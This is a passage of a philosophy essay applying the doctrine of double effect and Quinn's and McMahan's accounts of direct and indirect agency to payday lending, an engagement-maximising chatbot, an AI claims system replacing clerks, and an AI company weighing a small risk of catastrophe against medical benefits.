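The remaining candidate is causal inevitability, on which an agent intends whatever they know is bound to follow from their means. By this criterion the pilot with the huge bomb intends the deaths, but so does the tactical bomber if he is certain that civilians will die. Bennett points out that this would abolish the category of side effects foreseen as inevitable, which the doctrine was supposed to protect. Delaney once proposed something similar, that the pilot in the war-room case chooses the bombing and the deaths as a package because the deaths are a strong reason against bombing and he goes ahead anyway. After Nelkin and Rickless criticised this account, he conceded that it would also condemn ordinary tactical bombing, since civilian deaths are always a strong reason against dropping bombs.

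McMahan's more careful version requires the agent to intend some effect on the person who suffers, and to believe that this effect either is harmful under another description or will be enough to cause a significant harm or a high probability of one. The terror bomber meets this test because he intends his bombs to land on civilians and knows what that will do to them, while the tactical bomber intends no effect on civilians. This is the best of the causal proposals, but it still seems to miss the pilot who needs only a blast on a screen. It also counts someone who uses a flame-thrower against an attacker as harming him directly, although followers of Aquinas would say she intends only to stop him. McMahan accepts that the harm is direct and justifies it by the attacker's guilt.

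Joshua Stuchlik, who replied to Nelkin and Rickless in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017), thinks critics have exaggerated the difficulty. In *The Closeness Problem* (2021), a chapter of his book *Intention and Wrongdoing*, he argues that the doctrine of double effect needs no criterion of closeness. According to Schwenkler's review of the book, Stuchlik accepts that intentions can be very finely drawn but denies that this excuses the terror bomber. Schwenkler used to consider closeness an extremely serious problem, but the chapter persuaded him that it is probably not a real one.

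The holograms support Stuchlik's view of the bomber, who kills people to make them look dead. The explorers' case is harder, because anyone who defines intention narrowly may have to admit that the explorers did not intend the man's death, and then either permit the blast or object to it on other grounds. Bennett thinks that people who want to condemn a surgeon for crushing an unborn child's skull to save the mother should likewise look for other grounds and stop trying to prove that the surgeon intends the death.

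The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution of the problem has emerged, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest form of the objection remains unanswered. Quinn hoped to avoid the question, but Fitzpatrick thinks Quinn's approach still needs some notion of closeness. Chappell (2013), in *What Have I Done?*, looks instead to our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. By that standard the explorers killed a man, even if they say they intended only to blow him into small pieces. Delaney now thinks that hard cases call for moral judgement, and would like philosophers to stop producing ever more precise definitions.

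Someone judging a company can probably rely on ordinary understanding most of the time, provided they also ask how the company planned to achieve its stated goal, because a company that profits from a harm will rarely describe it as one.

### Payday lending and disguised means

A payday loan is a small loan that the borrower agrees to repay, with a fee, out of their next wages. Borrowers who can't repay it may be able to pay another fee to extend it, and some do this for months without reducing the debt. Monge and Hsieh (2020), in *Recovering the Logic of Double Effect for Business*, use double effect to explain why this kind of lending is exploitative. The key question is whether the lender's profit depends on trapping its borrowers.

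Suppose a lender charges $15 for each two-week loan of $100 and spends $40 on finding and checking each new customer. It loses $25 on anyone who repays on time and makes a profit only when a customer pays a third fee. It would go bankrupt if every borrower repaid promptly, so it needs people to stay in debt. A rival charges the same fee but spends only $5 on each new customer, so it makes $10 on the first loan. Some of its customers also stay in debt, but it would still be a viable business if none did, so their continued debt is a side effect. Being a side effect does not by itself justify the harm, any more than it did for Foot's oil merchants.

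If the second lender later notices that trapped borrowers are lucrative and makes early repayment harder in order to create more of them, trapping people is the purpose of that decision, even though the business could survive without trapping anyone. An investigator should therefore apply the test to particular decisions as well as to the business as a whole.

The first lender gets repeated fees by lending to people who can't afford to pay off the loan. Like the terror bomber, it might say that it doesn't need the hardship, only the fees, and would be delighted if the people paying them had money to spare. Fitzpatrick's distinction helps here. Paying every fortnight for a debt you can't escape is already a financial harm, and the lender needs that harm to continue. If the debt later causes the borrower to lose her home or her marriage, that is a further harm, which the lender doesn't need.

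*Responsibility in World Business* (2004), the United Nations University book that contains Bomann-Larsen's chapter, warns that companies may disguise means as side effects. A lender could do this without lying, by listing the money as "extension revenue" and expressing regret that some customers struggle. An investigator would learn more from the lender's accounts than from its regret, and could find out how much of the profit came from people who had extended a loan several times and what the managers did when that figure fell. If they changed the product to raise it again, they were pursuing the repeated extensions as a means, like the judge who persists when his victim proves hard to hang.

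### The example company's plan

Mass death serves no part of the example company's plan. The company earns revenue from customers and its medical benefits go to patients, so it needs both groups alive. If its staff became certain that the system was safe, the directors would be more eager to release it. If a catastrophe began and then stopped by itself, nobody at the company would try to start it again.

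A system's danger may be evidence that it has the abilities the company needs, but the danger does not help produce the revenue or the cures. A critic could object that the danger and the benefits are inseparable, since the staff may believe that any system clever enough to discover the cures would also be clever enough to cause a disaster. If someone convinced them that their system posed no danger, they might conclude that it was too weak to be useful and cancel the release. The tactical bomber reasons the same way when he hears that nobody will die and infers that his bombs will miss, even though the deaths are not his means of destroying the target.

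The definitions of closeness don't change this answer. Releasing a system is not the same as killing 800 million people, and it doesn't constitute killing them. No one at the company thinks the deaths are inevitable. McMahan's version requires the company to intend some effect on the victims that it believes will harm them, or probably will. The company does intend its customers to use the product, but it doesn't believe that using it will probably kill them, and most of the people at risk may never use it.

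The release is certain to expose people to the risk, and McMahan treats exposure to a risk as bad for a person in itself. Even so, the company doesn't intend this harm, because its plan would work just as well if nobody were exposed.

By contrast, if the company released a dangerous system to frighten governments into paying for protection, it would intend to put people in danger, even if it sincerely hoped that nobody would die. The company might say that it needed governments only to believe in the threat, but creating a real threat would be its means of making them believe.

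### Two invented AI products

A company that has no use for a catastrophe may still intend smaller harms. Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot funded by advertising, and most of its income comes from a small group of users who talk to the chatbot for six hours a day and have tried to cut down. The directors approve a feature that sends a message that sounds hurt whenever someone tries to leave, because it brought this group back in tests.

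If these users could stop whenever they wanted to, the feature would have no point and the company would lose most of its income. Their compulsive use is therefore a means, even if the directors say they want only long conversations, because the company gets those conversations by making it hard for people to leave. Losing control over how you spend your evenings is a harm in itself, much like being unable to get out of debt. The lost sleep and failed exams that follow are side effects, since a user who needed no sleep would be even more profitable. If the heaviest users began going to bed on time and the company rewrote the messages to keep them up, the rewrite would be equivalent to the terror bomber's second bomb.

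Compulsive use of a chatbot is a side effect if the company would still make its money after its heaviest users cut back to the amount they would choose on reflection.

Suppose a second company sells an AI system that processes insurance claims. Its salespeople tell an insurer that it can dismiss 200 clerks and save their wages. The company would have no savings to offer if the clerks stayed on the payroll, so it intends them to lose these jobs, and it would be misleading to call the dismissals a side effect. But it doesn't intend them to be unemployed or poor. If all 200 found better jobs the next morning, the insurer would save just as much and the company could charge the same price. If the company had sold the same system to help clerks handle more claims, any dismissals that followed would have been side effects.

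The lost wages are harder to classify, because the insurer's saving and the clerks' loss are the same money. A clerk with no other job to go to could reasonably say that losing her wages is the harm. The company seems to intend this loss, but not the hardship it may cause.

An intended setback can still be permissible. Businesses deliberately take customers from their rivals, and Monge and Hsieh use double effect to distinguish acceptable forms of competition from unacceptable ones. McMahan suggests that people who take part in markets may implicitly consent to certain harms like these. His suggestion fits rival firms better than clerks, who have to earn a living and were never asked about AI. But employers are generally free to stop paying for work they no longer need, whereas nobody is entitled to undermine a person's ability to stop using a chatbot and go to sleep. So replacing clerks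 is easier to defend than keeping users awake, although in both cases the company intends something that the people affected would rather avoid.

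## Quinn's distinction between harmful direct and indirect agency

The disputes about closeness all begin with whether an agent intends a harm. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, asks instead whether the agent intends to do anything with the people who come to harm. The terror bomber can keep arguing that he wanted his victims only to appear dead, but he can't deny that he wanted his bombs to land on them.

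### The definition

Quinn calls conduct like the terror bomber's harmful direct agency. By his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, harm comes to the victims "at least in part" from the agent's "deliberately involving them in something" to further a purpose "precisely by way of their being so involved".

"Deliberately" applies to the involvement, so the agent must intend to involve the victims but need not intend to harm them. "Precisely by way of" means that their involvement must itself further the agent's purpose. A kidnapper meets this requirement because he needs someone to hold for ransom, while a burglar who wakes the neighbours does not. "At least in part" allows the harm to have other causes, so the kidnapper's agency is still direct if his victim's weak heart contributed to the harm.

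Quinn deliberately left "something" vague. According to *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993), he considered requiring the agent to produce an effect on the victims. He chose the broader wording because of the pilot in the war-room case, who needs only a visible explosion over a city. The pilot still intends to explode bombs over the inhabitants, so he involves them in "something".

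Harmful indirect agency covers the remaining cases. Usually the agent has no use for the victims, as with the tactical bomber. But an agent can also have a use for people and harm them in some unrelated way. Suppose a factory owner hires a villager as his bookkeeper, and smoke from the factory's chimney later damages the lungs of everyone in the village. The harm to the bookkeeper is indirect because her work didn't contribute to it, even though the owner deliberately involved her in his business.

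Under Quinn's definition, the terror bomber's act counts as harmful direct agency whether or not he intends the civilians to die. As McMahan explains, it is enough that he intends them to "be violently impacted by the explosion of his bombs". The same is true of Foot's cave explorers, who involve the trapped man in the blast because they need it to move his body, whatever they intend about his death.

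In *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* (2014), Simon Fitzpatrick (not the Fitzpatrick who wrote about closeness) treats the definition as a question of whether the agent, given the situation, needs to involve the person in order to succeed. Someone who pushes the large man off the bridge needs him to stop the trolley, while someone who switches the trolley doesn't need the man on the side track. Simon Fitzpatrick argues that this version of the doctrine fits experiments on people's moral judgements better than its main rivals do, but he leaves open whether those judgements are correct.

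### Profiting from people and getting them out of the way

Quinn divides direct agency into opportunistic agency, in which the agent profits from the victims' presence, and eliminative agency, in which the agent removes victims who are an obstacle.

The philosopher Jonathan Quong explains the difference with two cases in Public Ethics Radio's *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012). In the first, someone has pushed a man off a cliff and he is about to land on you. He will survive but kill you unless you vaporise him with a ray gun. If you fire, you end up no better off than if he had never been there. In the second, you grab a bystander and use her as a shield against a missile. Without her you would have died, so you are taking advantage of her. Quong thinks this is much worse than shooting the falling man.

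The explorers' dynamite is eliminative, since they could have walked out if the man had not been stuck in the exit. So is the operation in which a surgeon crushes an unborn child's skull to save the mother. A blogger's summary of Quinn's article, *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (2010), suggests that this may be why many people see the operation differently from terror bombing. But eliminative agency can still be plainly wrong. If you are running from a murderer across a narrow bridge, you may not throw an innocent walker into the river to get her out of your way.

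The summary also describes a case in which people shoot through hostages to reach a criminal. Quinn thinks this is indirect agency, because they would fire the same way if the hostages weren't there. Companies should heed his warning that the doctrine is supposed to raise the barrier against direct agency and shouldn't be used to lower the barrier against indirect agency. The people who shot the hostages avoid the objection to direct agency, but they still have to justify the deaths.

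### Why it should matter that someone is used

Quinn's explanation comes from Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. A tactical bomber who accepts the deaths of a factory's neighbours presumes that destroying the factory matters more than their lives. The terror bomber makes a similar presumption about his own aim, but he also presumes that the civilians are available to help him achieve it. In a phrase Fischer and colleagues quote, he treats them "as if they were then and there for his purposes".

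Quinn's principle is that if people can be useful to a goal only by losing their lives, bodily integrity, freedom or something else their rights protect, they should normally serve it only if they choose to.

Quinn allows some harmful direct agency, but he says it needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency. He does not specify how much stronger. For example, saving five people might justify killing one person indirectly but not directly, while saving five thousand might justify killing him directly.

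The requirement of voluntary service helps with a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia raises about a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. Defenders of double effect traditionally excused him by saying that he only foresees his own death. But he deliberately involves himself in the explosion, so on Quinn's account this is direct agency and that excuse is unavailable. The philosopher Shelly Kagan points out that if a comrade had shoved him onto the grenade, we would certainly say that the comrade intended the harm. Quinn can reply that only the soldier who jumps has volunteered, which is surely the difference that matters to most people.

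### The doctors and their untreated patients

In Quinn's medical example, a new disease threatens people's lives, and doctors have too few resources to investigate it and treat everyone properly. In one version, they treat the patients who are easiest to cure and leave the stubborn cases untreated. In the other, they begin a crash research programme and leave the stubborn cases untreated in order to learn more about the disease. They reasonably expect the research to do as much good in the long run as the first policy would. In both versions, the untreated patients don't know about the decision and haven't agreed to it.

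If all the stubborn cases recovered overnight, the researchers would lose their subjects, while the doctors who were saving resources would lose nothing. The researchers need these patients to stay ill for a while, so they are engaged in harmful direct agency of the opportunistic kind. To classify them this way, Quinn doesn't have to decide whether they intend the deaths, which they don't need and may regret. It also doesn't matter that they only withhold treatment, since leaving people untreated can be a way of using them.

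Fischer and colleagues think Quinn's explanation fails here. If the objection to the research is that the patients never agreed to it, the same objection applies to the other policy, since those patients didn't agree either. Why should it be worse to harm people without their consent by using them than to harm them equally, also without their consent, by doing something else one finds useful?

Quinn could answer that the researchers need their patients' consent because they want a service from them, which a patient is entitled to refuse. The other doctors want nothing from the patients they turn away, and if they needed those patients' consent, every patient could veto where the drugs went and the doctors could treat hardly anyone. This is a good reply, but it explains only why one group may refuse. It doesn't show that dying for someone's research is worse than dying because the drugs went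 elsewhere, and some patients might prefer that others learned something from their deaths.

### Jack, Sam and Mary

Fischer and colleagues also argue that the definition puts cases in the wrong category. In one example, Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, but he would feel awkward with Sam sitting nearby. He invents a story about music at a coffeehouse, and Sam drives off to hear it. On the way, a drunk driver hits Sam's car and kills him.

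Jack deliberately got Sam out of the library, this served his purpose, and it contributed to Sam's death. He also violated Sam's right not to be deceived. So Jack seems to be guilty of harmful direct agency, although he had no idea that Sam was in danger.

One could reply that agency is direct only if the harm comes from exactly the aspect of the plan that helps the agent. Jack needed Sam out of the library, but Sam died because he was driving to a coffeehouse, and Jack could have got him out in many other ways. Fischer and colleagues answer that the terror bomber could say the same, since he needed the civilians only to seem dead and could perhaps have achieved that with special effects. If Jack's agency is indirect for this reason, so is the bomber's. To separate them, Quinn would have to say how close the useful part of a plan must be to the harm, which is the question he was trying to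 avoid.

A simpler solution is to count only harms that the agent foresees, as Quinn probably meant to do. Fischer and colleagues therefore change the story. Jack now knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and expects one of them to kill Sam, but he sends Sam out anyway. On Quinn's definition this is direct agency, but they think it should be indirect, because Jack has no more use for Sam's death than the tactical bomber has for the deaths of civilians.

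Quinn can stand by his definition here. Jack treats Sam as an obstacle and moves him into the path of the drunk drivers, which makes this eliminative agency. If Jack had instead played loud music to impress Mary, knowing that the noise would lure Sam into the road, he would have been just as callous, but he would not have been trying to get Sam out of the way.

In a more damaging case of theirs, Bill plans to run Sam over, but Sam notices Bill's flashy car, swerves in front of a truck and dies. What Bill intended for him never happened and can't have contributed to Sam's death, so Bill's agency is indirect on Quinn's definition. The same is true of a terror bomber who aims at a school and hits a hospital by mistake. Neither man's failure to carry out his plan should improve his moral position, so Quinn's definition needs repair.

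Fischer and colleagues then ask whether direct agency is harder to justify. In their example, a bomb is about to destroy some valuable books in a library. In one version, we send Mary to carry the bomb away without telling her what it is, and it kills her. In another, we carry the bomb to the far end of the library ourselves and leave it on the table where she is working. We use Mary only in the first version, but both acts seem equally hard to justify. Fischer and colleagues suggest that her death may seem especially objectionable in the second version because it serves no purpose.

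But no collection of books could justify killing Mary either way, so the example can't show whether one act needs more justification than the other. If the bomb threatened five people instead, and there were nowhere else to put it, many of those who would switch a trolley onto one person would probably let us move it to Mary's end of the room. Far fewer would let us trick her into carrying it. If so, the example supports Quinn once the stakes are high enough.

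### Jury service and the organ donor

A court that summons someone for jury service involves her deliberately and restricts her freedom. This example, from McMahan, seems to be harmful direct agency, but the court does nothing wrong. Quinn noticed the same problem with punishment and competition. He answered that direct agency makes an act worse only if the act would violate a right whatever the agent intended. Nobody has a right not to receive a jury summons, so direct agency does not make the summons worse.

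McMahan argues that this restriction excuses too much. A passer-by finds an accident victim who will die within a day unless he gets first aid in the next five minutes. She is willing to give it despite a one in ten thousand risk of catching a fatal disease. Then she sees his donor card and remembers that two of her friends need transplants, so she withholds first aid and only calls an ambulance, which will keep him alive just long enough for surgeons to use his organs.

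Suppose instead that she had held back for fear of infection. McMahan thinks this would violate no right, most likely because the victim has no right to her help. But if he has no such right, Quinn can raise no special objection when she holds back to get his organs, which is the kind of behaviour people expect double effect to condemn.

Quinn had considered a similar case, in which I am about to do you a favour I don't owe you but stop when I see how to profit from your trouble. He thought that my motive may be bad but can't create a duty to help you. McMahan agrees that there is no duty to help, but replies that the passer-by has another acceptable option, which is to leave the victim without aiming to use him. This reply relies heavily on intention, because she would walk away and the victim would die either way.

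Someone could defend Quinn by saying that every innocent person in need has a right to help. McMahan objects that having a right would then be no different from having a need, so the restriction would have no effect. His objection also threatens Quinn's medical example, since Quinn only presumes that people with the new disease have some right to treatment. The threat is limited, because doctors owe more to someone they have accepted as a patient than a stranger would. McMahan allows that people can acquire such rights through promises, payment and special relationships.

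*The Scope of the Means Principle*, a paper about Quong's similar theory, describes a cleaner case. A trolley is about to paralyse five people. Billy has slipped on ice and is sliding into its path, where his body will slow it enough to save them. Sarah could easily catch him, but she lets him slide. In the comparison case, one trolley is heading for the five and another for Timmy, and Sarah can stop only one. She saves the five and lets the other trolley paralyse Timmy.

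Sarah seems to do nothing wrong to Timmy, and doesn't owe him compensation. His need for rescue competes with the needs of five others, so he has no right that she save him. But the same is true of Billy. If leaving Billy is wrong, as it seems to be, the reason must be that Sarah is using him, not that he already had a right to rescue. This is strong evidence against Quinn's restriction.

McMahan's own revision keeps direct agency but drops the requirement of a prior right. Under this revision, agency is direct whenever the agent intends an effect on someone that is bad for that person, or that the agent believes will cause significant harm or a high probability of it. The passer-by meets this test because she intends the victim's injuries to go untreated and knows that this will kill him. Bill and the bomber who hits the wrong building also meet it, because the test depends on what the agent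 intends to bring about, not on what actually happens.

McMahan deals with the jury summons by introducing what he calls nullifiers, facts that cancel the usual significance of intention. Here the nullifier is people's moral duty to serve. Consent can be another, and so can an attacker's guilt. The weakness is that the list has no obvious end, so a defender could add a new nullifier whenever the theory led to an unwelcome conclusion, whereas Quinn at least offered a single condition. Even so, McMahan's version handles more of the cases and is probably the better one for judging a company.

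### The surgeon who wants a promotion

In *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Reibetanz attacks Quinn's explanation itself. She takes him to mean that direct agency is wrong because it comes from the objectionable attitude of seeing other people as tools for one's own purposes.

Her counterexample is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for his organs. He refuses only because a senior colleague is watching and he wants a promotion. Had he been alone, he would have killed the man with few regrets. His refusal depends on the attitude that Quinn condemns, because someone who respected the healthy man would not need the promotion as a reason to spare him. If acting from this attitude makes an act wrong, the surgeon was wrong to refuse, which is absurd because he did the right thing for a bad reason.

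The same surgeon later walks past a trolley line, still angry with himself for letting his patients die. He sees a trolley about to hit five people and switches it to a track with one. Most people think switching is permissible. But he feels the need to make amends only because he believes he should have used the healthy man, so his bad attitude partly explains this act too. Reibetanz concludes that we may learn about a person's character from the attitude but can't use it to determine which acts are wrong.

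She also considers a different reading of Quinn, on which the wrong is the agent's act of involving people in his plans without giving them a chance to consent. The surgeon involves nobody in this way, so her examples no longer apply. But she thinks this reading would make it wrong to benefit people as a means without asking them. A restaurant owner who keeps the street outside well lit to attract customers would wrong everyone who walks home more safely because of the light.

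Quinn can reply that, as he words it, people's service must be voluntary only when being useful would deprive them of something their rights protect, and a well-lit street deprives pedestrians of no such thing. But this reply relies on rights, the part of his theory that the cases of the accident victim and Billy challenge. A defender who follows McMahan could instead say that people must consent before others use them in ways that harm them.

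Nye, in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, also wants to keep double effect without judging acts by the agent's state of mind. He thinks a rule against certain intentions encourages a narcissistic obsession with the purity of our own hearts. On his reading, the doctrine denies that good ends justify harmful means. This reading applies well to companies, because an investigator can study what a company does to people without first having to find out how its directors regard them.

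### The people a catastrophe would kill

The example company has no use for most of the people its system might kill. A farmer who has never used a computer contributes nothing to the company's revenue or its medical research. He isn't an obstacle either, since the company gains nothing by removing him. If he dies in the catastrophe, he is therefore a victim of indirect agency.

Some of the dead would be customers, whom the company deliberately involves. Whether this matters depends on how the catastrophe happens. If the system escapes from a data centre and releases a virus, customers die in the same way as everyone else. Their subscriptions have nothing to do with it, so their case is like that of the bookkeeper who breathes the factory's smoke.

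But suppose the system becomes dangerous because millions of customers have connected it to their bank accounts, hospitals and power stations. The company wanted them to make these connections, and the connections contributed to their deaths. On a literal reading of Quinn's definition, this looks like direct agency towards the customers, though not towards the farmer.

Quinn could reply that selling a product to willing buyers violates no right, provided the seller is honest about the danger. A company that hid its staff's estimate could not use this reply, because it would have deceived its customers much as Jack deceived Sam. On McMahan's version, the charge fails if the company doesn't believe that connecting the system will bring its customers a significant harm or a high probability of one. His definition does not specify whether the staff's estimate of 1% counts as a high probability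 when the harm is death.

So nearly all the victims, perhaps all, are victims of indirect agency. For Quinn, this means they can't complain that the company used them. They can still complain that it risked their lives for too little benefit, and nothing in his theory weakens that complaint.

### Releasing a system in order to learn from the public

AI companies sometimes release a system partly to find out what people will do with it. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment and has publicly defended it. It argues that laboratory tests cannot reveal every use and misuse, so it should release systems in stages and learn from what happens. It also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt. That time benefits the public, but learning from what people do with the systems makes the public part of the company's research.

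Suppose the example company first releases a weaker system to see what people ask, knowing that the system will sometimes give bad advice. A woman with chest pains asks whether she should go to hospital. The system tells her to rest, and she has a heart attack at home.

Her heart attack is a side effect by the ordinary test, because the company could have learned just as much from her question if the system had answered correctly. But the company released the system so that people like her would ask it questions, and her question contributed to the harm. That fits Quinn's definition of direct agency, specifically the opportunistic kind, because the company would learn nothing without users.

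It doesn't help the company's case that she was only one of many users and that it could have managed without her. In the library example, we could have sent someone else or even a robot to fetch the bomb, but we still used Mary.

A company selling a product for money profits most from subscribers who pay every month and never log in, but a company that wants to learn needs people to use the system, and to use it in ways its staff didn't think of. Those are also the ways it has had the least chance to make safe.

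Even so, most releases of this kind are easier to defend than the research on untreated patients. The doctors need their patients to stay ill, while the company learns from good answers as well as bad ones, and the woman might have received a good one. McMahan's version reflects this difference by not counting the company's agency as direct, since the company doesn't believe that asking a question will probably harm the person who asks.

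The company loses this defence if it discovers that the system regularly gives dangerous advice about chest pain but postpones the repair to see what happens to people who follow that advice. It would then need the fault to keep affecting the people it was watching, just as the doctors need the disease to continue. Quinn and McMahan would both have reason to object, and the company could not answer them by saying it hoped everyone would recover.

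### Bystanders and consent

Bystanders are harder to classify than users. Suppose a man who has never used the system loses his savings to a fraudster who wrote convincing emails with it. Under Quong's test, which *The Scope of the Means Principle* quotes, whether someone has been used depends on whether the act could succeed in the absence of that person and his rightful property. If the company wants to know what fraudsters ask for, it can learn this from its records of their requests and does not need the man or his money, so he is a victim of indirect agency.

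But if the company wants to know how many people the emails deceive, somebody has to receive them, and the public becomes part of the experiment. An investigator could check whether the company wanted this information by looking at its measurement plans from before the release.

Consent makes a large difference for users. Quinn asks that people serve a goal voluntarily, and McMahan says that consent can cancel the special objection to direct agency. Quong's principle is stricter because its exception for consent requires that the person agreed to the harm, not just to being useful.

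The woman with chest pains may have ticked a box that lets the company study her conversations, but she has consented to the risk of bad medical advice only if she also understood that the system was experimental and might be wrong about something this serious. The company can't list every danger, because it is releasing the system partly to discover them. But people can knowingly agree to unknown dangers, as volunteers in drug trials do. Someone who thinks she is using a finished product hasn't done that. An employee whose manager requires her to use the system hasn't made much of a choice either.

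No user can consent on behalf of the man who lost his savings. If his involvement didn't serve the company's purposes, Quinn's principle doesn't require his consent. People who never chose to deal with the system may therefore get weaker protection from this principle than people who signed up for it. They have to rely on the proportionality and minimisation conditions.

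## Risked harm and statistically certain harm

Philosophers usually test double effect on harms that the agent is sure will happen, but the example company's staff think it 99% likely that their system will kill nobody. A defender of the company could say that taking this chance is less serious than causing deaths it expects. Whether that is true depends on how large the chance is and what is at stake, and believers in double effect would add whether the company wants the harm to happen.

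### The wealthy uncle

McMahan separates probability from intention with two stories. In the first, a man asks his wealthy uncle to run out and roll up the car windows when it starts to rain. He realises that there is about a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike his uncle, but ignores the risk as negligible. Lightning strikes and kills the uncle. In the second, the nephew stands to inherit his uncle's fortune and is looking for a safe way to get it. He sends his uncle out to the car hoping that lightning will strike him, and it does.

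The errand and the odds are the same in both stories, but to McMahan the difference in intention seems "entirely to transform the morality of the action". He claims that a special objection applies to what the greedy nephew does but not to what the innocent nephew does, without insisting that the greedy nephew is a murderer.

If McMahan is right, a person can intend a harm he knows is very unlikely. The greedy nephew chose a method that would almost certainly fail, but when it worked, he got what he intended. So a company can't show that it doesn't intend a harm just by showing that the harm is improbable.

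The stories also pose a problem for Quinn. Both nephews deliberately involve the uncle in an errand that leads to his death, so both seem to meet Quinn's definition of direct agency. But his restriction to acts that would violate a right anyway excludes both cases, because nobody has a right not to be asked to close a car window.

McMahan's own version applies only to the greedy nephew, who intends to expose his uncle to the lightning. The innocent nephew intends his uncle to go outside and knows that this carries a small risk. But McMahan counts a risk that comes with what we intend only if it involves a high probability of significant harm, because almost anything we ask of other people carries some risk.

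This limit works well for errands in the rain, but it gives too little weight to how bad the harm would be. A 1% chance of death is low, yet few people would send an uncle out to the car at that risk. A nephew who did so to keep his seats dry would be callous, even if he was fond of his uncle and wanted him back safely. The innocent nephew is blameless largely because his uncle was in almost no danger.

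The example company can't make the same claim. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten gives the average person about a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, which is a thousand times the uncle's risk.

### Intending a risk and intending the harm

A person can intend to put people in danger without intending them to come to harm. Suppose a promoter sells tickets to watch volunteers play Russian roulette. The danger has to be real, because the audience is paying to see people risk their lives. But the promoter doesn't need anyone to die, and would prefer all the volunteers to survive and play again the next week. The risk is his means of making money, and any death is a side effect.

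Alison McIntyre, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect, thinks people also intend risks in cases where they do nothing wrong. A surgeon operates on a patient who will otherwise die, knowing the operation may kill him. Defenders of double effect say she foresees his possible death but doesn't intend it. McIntyre considers this explanation incomplete because it implicitly compares the surgeon with someone who kills out of malice, whereas double effect is supposed to compare side effects with means.

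The explanation also leaves out what the surgeon does intend. She chose the operation because it was less dangerous than the disease, and McIntyre argues that she tries to save her patient by imposing this lower risk. If he dies, she can't deny that the operation contributed to his death. McIntyre concludes that imposing the risk is direct agency in Quinn's sense, that it is permissible, and that double effect can't explain why.

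She is right about direct agency, since the surgeon deliberately involves the patient in the operation that may kill him. It is less clear that the surgeon intends the risk. If a perfectly safe version of the operation existed, the surgeon would switch to it at once and the patient would be better off, whereas a perfectly safe revolver would ruin the promoter. The surgeon prefers the operation because its risk is low, but this doesn't show that she intends the risk, just as choosing the cheapest hotel doesn't show that someone aims to spend money.

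The example company is like the surgeon in this respect, because a guarantee of safety would improve its plan. A company that used a dangerous system to frighten governments into paying for protection would be more like the promoter.

### The benefit or the catastrophe

McIntyre takes another example from the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke. A parent in a burning building throws a child out of the window to save it from certain death, knowing the fall may kill it. Uniacke describes the good and bad effects in such cases as "incompatible outcomes". The child will either survive or die, whereas the tactical bomber expects to both destroy the factory and kill its neighbours.

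The example company's choice is closer to the parent's. It may get the cures or the catastrophe, but the deaths are not a by-product of the cures. The two outcomes could partly overlap. The system might cure patients for three years before it killed anyone, and the survivors of any catastrophe short of human extinction might still be able to use the medicines the system had discovered.

This makes it very easy to meet Mangan's third condition, that the bad effect must not bring about the good one. A child's death can't be the means of saving that child's life, and a catastrophe can't be the means to cures that will arrive only if it doesn't happen. So the company deserves little credit for meeting this condition.

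The proportionality condition is harder for the company to meet than for the tactical bomber, who can point to the ruined factory when asked what the neighbours died for. If the company's gamble goes badly, it may have no cures to point to, and it will have to defend its decision by what it could reasonably expect beforehand. That can be a good defence, and most people would accept it from a parent whose child died in the fall.

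But the defence depends heavily on the estimate. The bomber may misjudge how many civilians will die and still destroy the factory. If the company's staff estimate the risk at 1% when the evidence supports 10%, the company is taking ten times the risk it thought it was, for the same cures.

### Whether double effect was built for gambles

In *Aquinas's Account of Double Effect*, T. A. Cavanaugh argues that double effect began with a case of risk. Aquinas asked whether a man may risk his attacker's life, while modern writers discuss actions that inevitably cause harm, usually with bombers as the example. Cavanaugh denies that Aquinas's account extends to inevitable harm, because someone who acts knowing that harm is inevitable cannot claim merely to risk it.

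If he is right, the example company is closer to Aquinas's original case than the tactical bomber is. This doesn't help the company much, because Aquinas was excusing a man who endangers the person trying to kill him, and the farmer who has never used a computer has not attacked anyone.

Catholic writers have also considered probability as part of the proportionality condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Cataldo reports that the tradition considers five factors when assessing a bad effect, including how certain the effect is and how far it depends on the act. Presumably, a less certain harm needs a weaker reason to justify it.

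The doctrine of double effect can be applied to risks, but an unlikely harm counts for less under it than a certain one, much as it would for the doctrine's critics. Its distinctive claim is that an intended risk is harder to justify than an equally large risk that the agent only foresees. McMahan's uncle stories are good evidence for this claim only if the greedy nephew acts wrongly, rather than being a worse person who does the same thing as the innocent nephew.

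### Whose danger a rescue reduces

The surgeon's and the parent's actions are also easier to justify for a reason unrelated to intention, which is that each imposes a risk on someone who would be in greater danger without it. The patient would otherwise die of the disease and the child would die in the fire, so both have reason to welcome the risk.

A company can't assume that it is rescuing the people it endangers. It might argue that its medicines will lower everyone's overall chance of dying, but this is true of a particular person only if the medicines reduce her chance of an early death by more than the one in a thousand that the release adds. They might easily do that for a woman with a cancer that the system is likely to cure, but do nothing for a healthy young farmer whose village has no clinic. The release would endanger him for the sake of other people even if it lowered the average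 person's risk.

A more ambitious argument compares the company with the parent in the burning building. Less careful rivals may be about to release even more dangerous systems, and the company's release may make theirs less likely or less harmful. If so, the release might lower the farmer's risk too, and the comparison would be fair. A related argument could draw on Cataldo's list, because a harm that would happen anyway depends less on the company's act.

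The parent can see the flames, but the company has to show that its rivals really would go ahead, and that its own release would hold them back rather than hurry them. The staff's 1% estimate covers only what may happen if the company trains and releases its system, so the company also needs an estimate of what will happen if it doesn't. If that second estimate is 3%, the release may well be a rescue, but if it is 0.1%, the company is adding to the danger it says it is fighting.

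### Harm that is certain to reach someone

Suppose five million people each send an uncle out into a storm, and each uncle separately faces a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal lightning strike. The chance that at least one uncle will die is more than 99%. A death is therefore statistically certain, although nobody can say which uncle will die. Yet it seems that none of the five million people who sent them did anything wrong.

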